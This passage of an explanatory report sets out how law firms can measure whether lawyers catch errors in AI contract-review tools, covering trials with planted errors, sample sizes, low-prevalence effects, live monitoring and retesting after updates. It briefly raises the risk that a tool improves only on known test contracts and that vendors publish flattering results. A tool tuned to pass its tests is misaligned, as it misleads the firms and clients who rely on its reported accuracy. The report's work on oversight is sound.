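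An average across all findings can hide the effect of a signal. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers helped considerably on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, but made no significant difference on the 76 it had answered incorrectly. Flags that set out two readings of a clause may carry a similar risk, because a lawyer may choose between the readings without considering that both could be wrong.

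The trial should score the final advice as well as whether the reviewer noticed a problem. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts with an AI system that rates teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, so they could partly tell the two apart. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. A lawyer could similarly write "check this" beside the liability cap and still send the client advice that gives the cap as £1.2 million.

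The experts caught 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest. A trial of a contract review tool therefore needs planted errors of different sizes, such as a cap that is wrong by a factor of ten and a clause in which the tool misread "paid" as "payable".

### How many errors and reviewers the trial needs

Suppose reviewers without signals catch 30% of wrong findings, and the firm wants to detect a rise to 50%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number needed in each group:

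n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ at 0.30 and p₂ at 0.50, the result is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04, or about 90 wrong findings per group.

That figure assumes that every wrong finding goes to a different reviewer. If each lawyer sees six, their answers may be alike because they depend on how careful that lawyer is. Six answers from one lawyer then carry less information than one answer from each of six lawyers, so the firm multiplies the figure by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of wrong findings each lawyer sees and r is the correlation between one lawyer's answers. With six findings and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5. The trial then needs about 135 wrong findings per group, which means 23 lawyers in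 each group and 69 in all.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.2, although they vary widely. The table gives the approximate number of wrong findings per group when each lawyer sees six:

| Rise in the share caught | No correlation | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
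| 30% to 50% | 90 | 135 | 180 |
| 30% to 45% | 160 | 240 | 320 |
| 30% to 40% | 350 | 530 | 710 |

To detect a ten-point improvement, a firm would need about 90 lawyers in each group, assuming a correlation of 0.1. Few firms could run that trial alone. Showing each lawyer more wrong findings reduces the number of lawyers needed, but less than one might expect. Even with 12 wrong findings per lawyer, the 20-point comparison needs 16 lawyers per group.

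These numbers cover only one comparison, which the firm should choose in advance. The obvious choice is between assistance with signals and assistance without them. If the firm wants equally strong conclusions about all three pairs of groups, it will need about 180 wrong findings per group instead of 135, using a common correction for multiple comparisons.

Even a trial of the right size gives only a rough estimate of the benefit. If it measured a 20-point rise, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. Naqvi and colleagues also advise against using a small pilot to predict the size of an effect, because its estimate is too unreliable. A pilot is better for measuring how long reviews take, how much lawyers vary and how many drop out.

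The formula treats the errors as interchangeable, but some are much easier to spot than others. If all the lawyers see the same six errors, the result may depend on which six were chosen. The organisers should draw errors from a larger pool and give each group errors that are equally hard to spot.

### Why frequent planted errors make reviewers more alert

A trial with six errors among 30 findings has an error rate of 20%. If the tool is normally wrong on 2% of its findings, reviewers in the trial will see errors ten times as often as they do at work, and will probably look harder for them.

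Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, measured this effect in breast-cancer screening. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the scans showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 scans in one session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work but only 12% in the test session. All six readers in the test session found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

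The radiologists also knew that the later session was a test, so the frequency of cancer may not explain the whole difference. But laboratory research supports frequency as a cause. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%.

A contract trial at realistic error rates would take a long time. At an error rate of 2%, a lawyer has to check 300 findings to encounter six wrong ones, which takes five hours at a minute each. A practical compromise is to compare the groups at a higher error rate, the same for each, and include some contracts with no errors. The firm should not expect the same catch rate at work. The difference between the groups may not carry over either, because alert reviewers may need a flag less than tired ones do.

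### Monitor live use

Tests before release cannot reproduce all the conditions of real work. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the US standards agency NIST drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found wide agreement that organisations should monitor AI systems in use, but few validated methods for doing so. Who should monitor them, and how often, are still open questions.

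The share of findings that lawyers accept is the easiest figure to collect, but on its own it doesn't show whether they are catching the tool's errors. Suppose a tool is right on 98 of 100 findings. A lawyer who rejects only the two wrong findings has an acceptance rate of 98%, but so does a lawyer who rejects two findings at random and will probably miss both errors. Williams makes the same point about work that reviewers approve at the first attempt, which may mean either that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient.

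*Adoption Telemetry* (2026) warns that careless approval can look like success, because the usage data show many completed tasks and no overrides. It proposes recording whether each output was accepted after review, overridden, escalated to a person, abandoned, or passed through without review. The proposal is untested, and many systems do not link a human correction to the output it replaced. A contract tool should therefore store each finding with the lawyer's final wording so that someone can compare them.

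A high override rate is no better proof. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends looking at the reasons for corrections, the time spent on reviews, and individual cases. Each month, a second lawyer could recheck a random sample of accepted findings and another of overridden ones. This would show how often the first lawyer accepted a wrong finding or rejected a right one.

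The time a lawyer spends on each flag can help the firm choose which reviews to recheck. Three seconds may be enough to confirm the governing law, but not to resolve the two readings of the liability cap. The software should also record whether the lawyer opened the clause, because a flag can stay on the screen while the lawyer is away. If the firm turns these times into targets, lawyers will leave the window open to meet them. Praising the fastest reviewers, on the other hand, encourages them to accept findings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding a system should not harm a person's career where managers measure throughput.

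Disputes show which errors were expensive, but they arise years later and reveal only mistakes that someone contested. Corrections from the other side during negotiation come sooner. In both cases, the firm needs to have kept the documents, the tool's version, the finding, the flag and the lawyer's decision to tell whether the tool misread a clause or the lawyer ignored a correct warning.

### Hidden test errors

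Airports already test baggage screeners during normal work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes software that projects an image of a gun or explosive into a traveller's bag on the X-ray screen. When a screener reports the threat, the software identifies it as a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

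Such tests may also improve performance. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, where only 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 test displays, some or all of which contained a T, made the students better at finding the real Ts, without a significant rise in false alarms. But when the students had two kinds of target to find, their improvement on each kind depended on how often the tests included it. Planting wrong dates in contract findings may therefore do little to help lawyers catch wrong liability caps.

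Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites an experiment in which bursts of frequent targets raised detection but also false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. All these tasks involve looking at images, so the results are only a rough guide to reading contracts.

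A law firm should not plant false findings in a client's live matter, because one could end up in the advice. It can instead put fictional agreements, or old ones it has permission to use, into the normal queue and block them from leaving the firm. Lawyers should know that the firm does this, but not which agreements are tests. Evans and colleagues obtained written consent from their radiologists, none of whom reported recognising an inserted scan.

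A firm can use planted errors to assess a team much sooner than it can assess one lawyer. If a lawyer catches two of four planted errors, the 95% range for that lawyer's true catch rate is about 7% to 93%.

### Retest after every update

Vendors can change a model without notice, and Williams adds that even an unchanged tool can become wrong when the law changes. The firm should therefore repeat the first-stage tests after the model, the playbook questions or the relevant law changes, and when a new supplier's template becomes common.

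After an update, the firm should compare the old and new versions of the tool finding by finding. An update that fixes ten errors and introduces ten others leaves accuracy unchanged, but the new errors may all be in liability caps. If the flags themselves change, or appear much more or less often, the firm should also repeat at least a small version of the reviewer trial. It should withhold some test contracts from the vendor and replace them over time, because otherwise the tool may improve only on the test.

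### An attempt to track trust during use

Some researchers want software to detect over-trust as it happens. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that compares two scores between 0 and 1. One estimates how trustworthy the system is, and the other estimates how much the user trusts it. The trust score depends mainly on whether the user accepts each answer and partly on the user's own ratings. If it exceeds the trustworthiness score by more than a set amount, the chatbot tells the user to verify the output carefully.

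Fifteen people used the system for tasks in hiring, finance or law, and the researchers logged 144 steps. A hidden observer added flaws to some answers and lowered the system's score each time. In 16 of 25 such cases, the user's trust score did not change. In 26 steps, the standard warning appeared alone when the user seemed to trust the system too much, and the trust score also stayed the same in 21 of them.

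The design also had a fault in its starting scores. The system's score began at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general-knowledge test, while the users' scores began between 0.54 and 0.75. CRiDiT therefore classified all 15 users as trusting it too little before they had seen any answers. Its standard message for that situation includes the words "You can rely on it to improve efficiency". In a contract tool, the same rule would encourage lawyers to be less careful before anyone knew how well the tool read contracts.

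Legal tasks triggered the fewest interventions, on 64% of steps, compared with 82% in finance and 69% in hiring. The researchers had expected legal tasks to trigger the most because they had set the strictest threshold for them. Lawyers would probably start to ignore warnings that appeared at any of these rates.

Ding and colleagues say their study tests their design, not its effect on users, and it is useful for that. They recommend starting from evidence about the task at hand, or leaving the comparison blank until there is enough. But the observer's judgments determined the system's score, and an unchanged trust score does not show that a user missed the flaw. For a law firm, counting how many known errors its lawyers catch is simpler and more informative than estimating how they feel about the tool.

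### The evidence that professional rules assume

In July 2026, Williams argued that legal bodies require careful review of AI output but lack data on how often the tools fail, how badly they fail, and how likely reviewers are to notice. Williams examined the rules, policies and guidance that apply in New York's courts and found repeated requests for error rates and independent tests, but no body of evidence that provides them.

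Institutions rely on procedures such as written policies, training and sign-offs. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, a law firm's policy required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them still filed documents containing invented material. The policy did not specify how much checking the tool and the task required. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes the general point that a record of a person accepting something does not establish that it is correct.

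The argument is persuasive, but Williams goes slightly too far in saying that existing studies do not grade the severity of errors or measure how often people catch them. Worledge and colleagues did both for court files, and the experiment on non-disclosure agreements measured how often reviewers caught a model's mistakes. However, these are isolated studies of particular tools, and neither provides a figure for the product a lawyer is using.

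Contract review may also be easier to measure than the legal drafting that most concerns Williams. Courts accept software for electronic disclosure because it sorts a fixed set of documents, people can check a sample at reasonable cost, and an error rate is the right standard. Many contract findings nearly meet these conditions. For example, lawyers can check by sampling whether a tool correctly identified which of 1,000 agreements contain an audit clause, although it is much harder to score whether a proposed redline serves the client.

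### Who should produce the data

Vendors can run the first-stage tests most cheaply and know when their models change, but they also have the strongest reason to publish flattering results. *Adoption Telemetry* argues that a vendor cannot supply neutral measurements, because it defines the measures, can revise them and applies them only to its own product. Vendors should still publish error rates by clause type and version, but an independent tester should choose the test contracts and keep them secret.

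Firms have the real contracts and reviewers, so only they can monitor live use. But their samples are small, and each firm tends to measure something different. Many aren't ready to measure at all. Williams cites a 2026 survey in which 83% of in-house legal leaders could not tell whether their AI spending was working. Shared software that runs the same tests on each firm's private documents would let firms pool the counts without revealing a client's contract.

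Professional liability insurers are well placed to measure severity because they see what mistakes cost across many firms. But they see only mistakes that lead to claims, and may prefer to keep the data for setting prices. They could contribute most by asking firms to record whether an AI tool was involved in an error and whether the tool had raised a flag.

Courts, bar associations and standards agencies should define the measures and pay for reviewer trials too large for one firm. They are less suited to running the tests themselves. The members of New York's advisory committee on AI, for example, are judges, administrators, lawyers and academics who serve alongside their regular duties. In electronic disclosure, computing researchers developed the evaluation methods and lawyers supplied the legal knowledge. Williams recommends the same collaboration here.

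Until such data exist, a firm can include some terms that support testing in the purchase contract. The contract should require the vendor to give notice before it changes the model, keep the old version available while the firm retests, and let the firm export a record of every finding, flag and decision.
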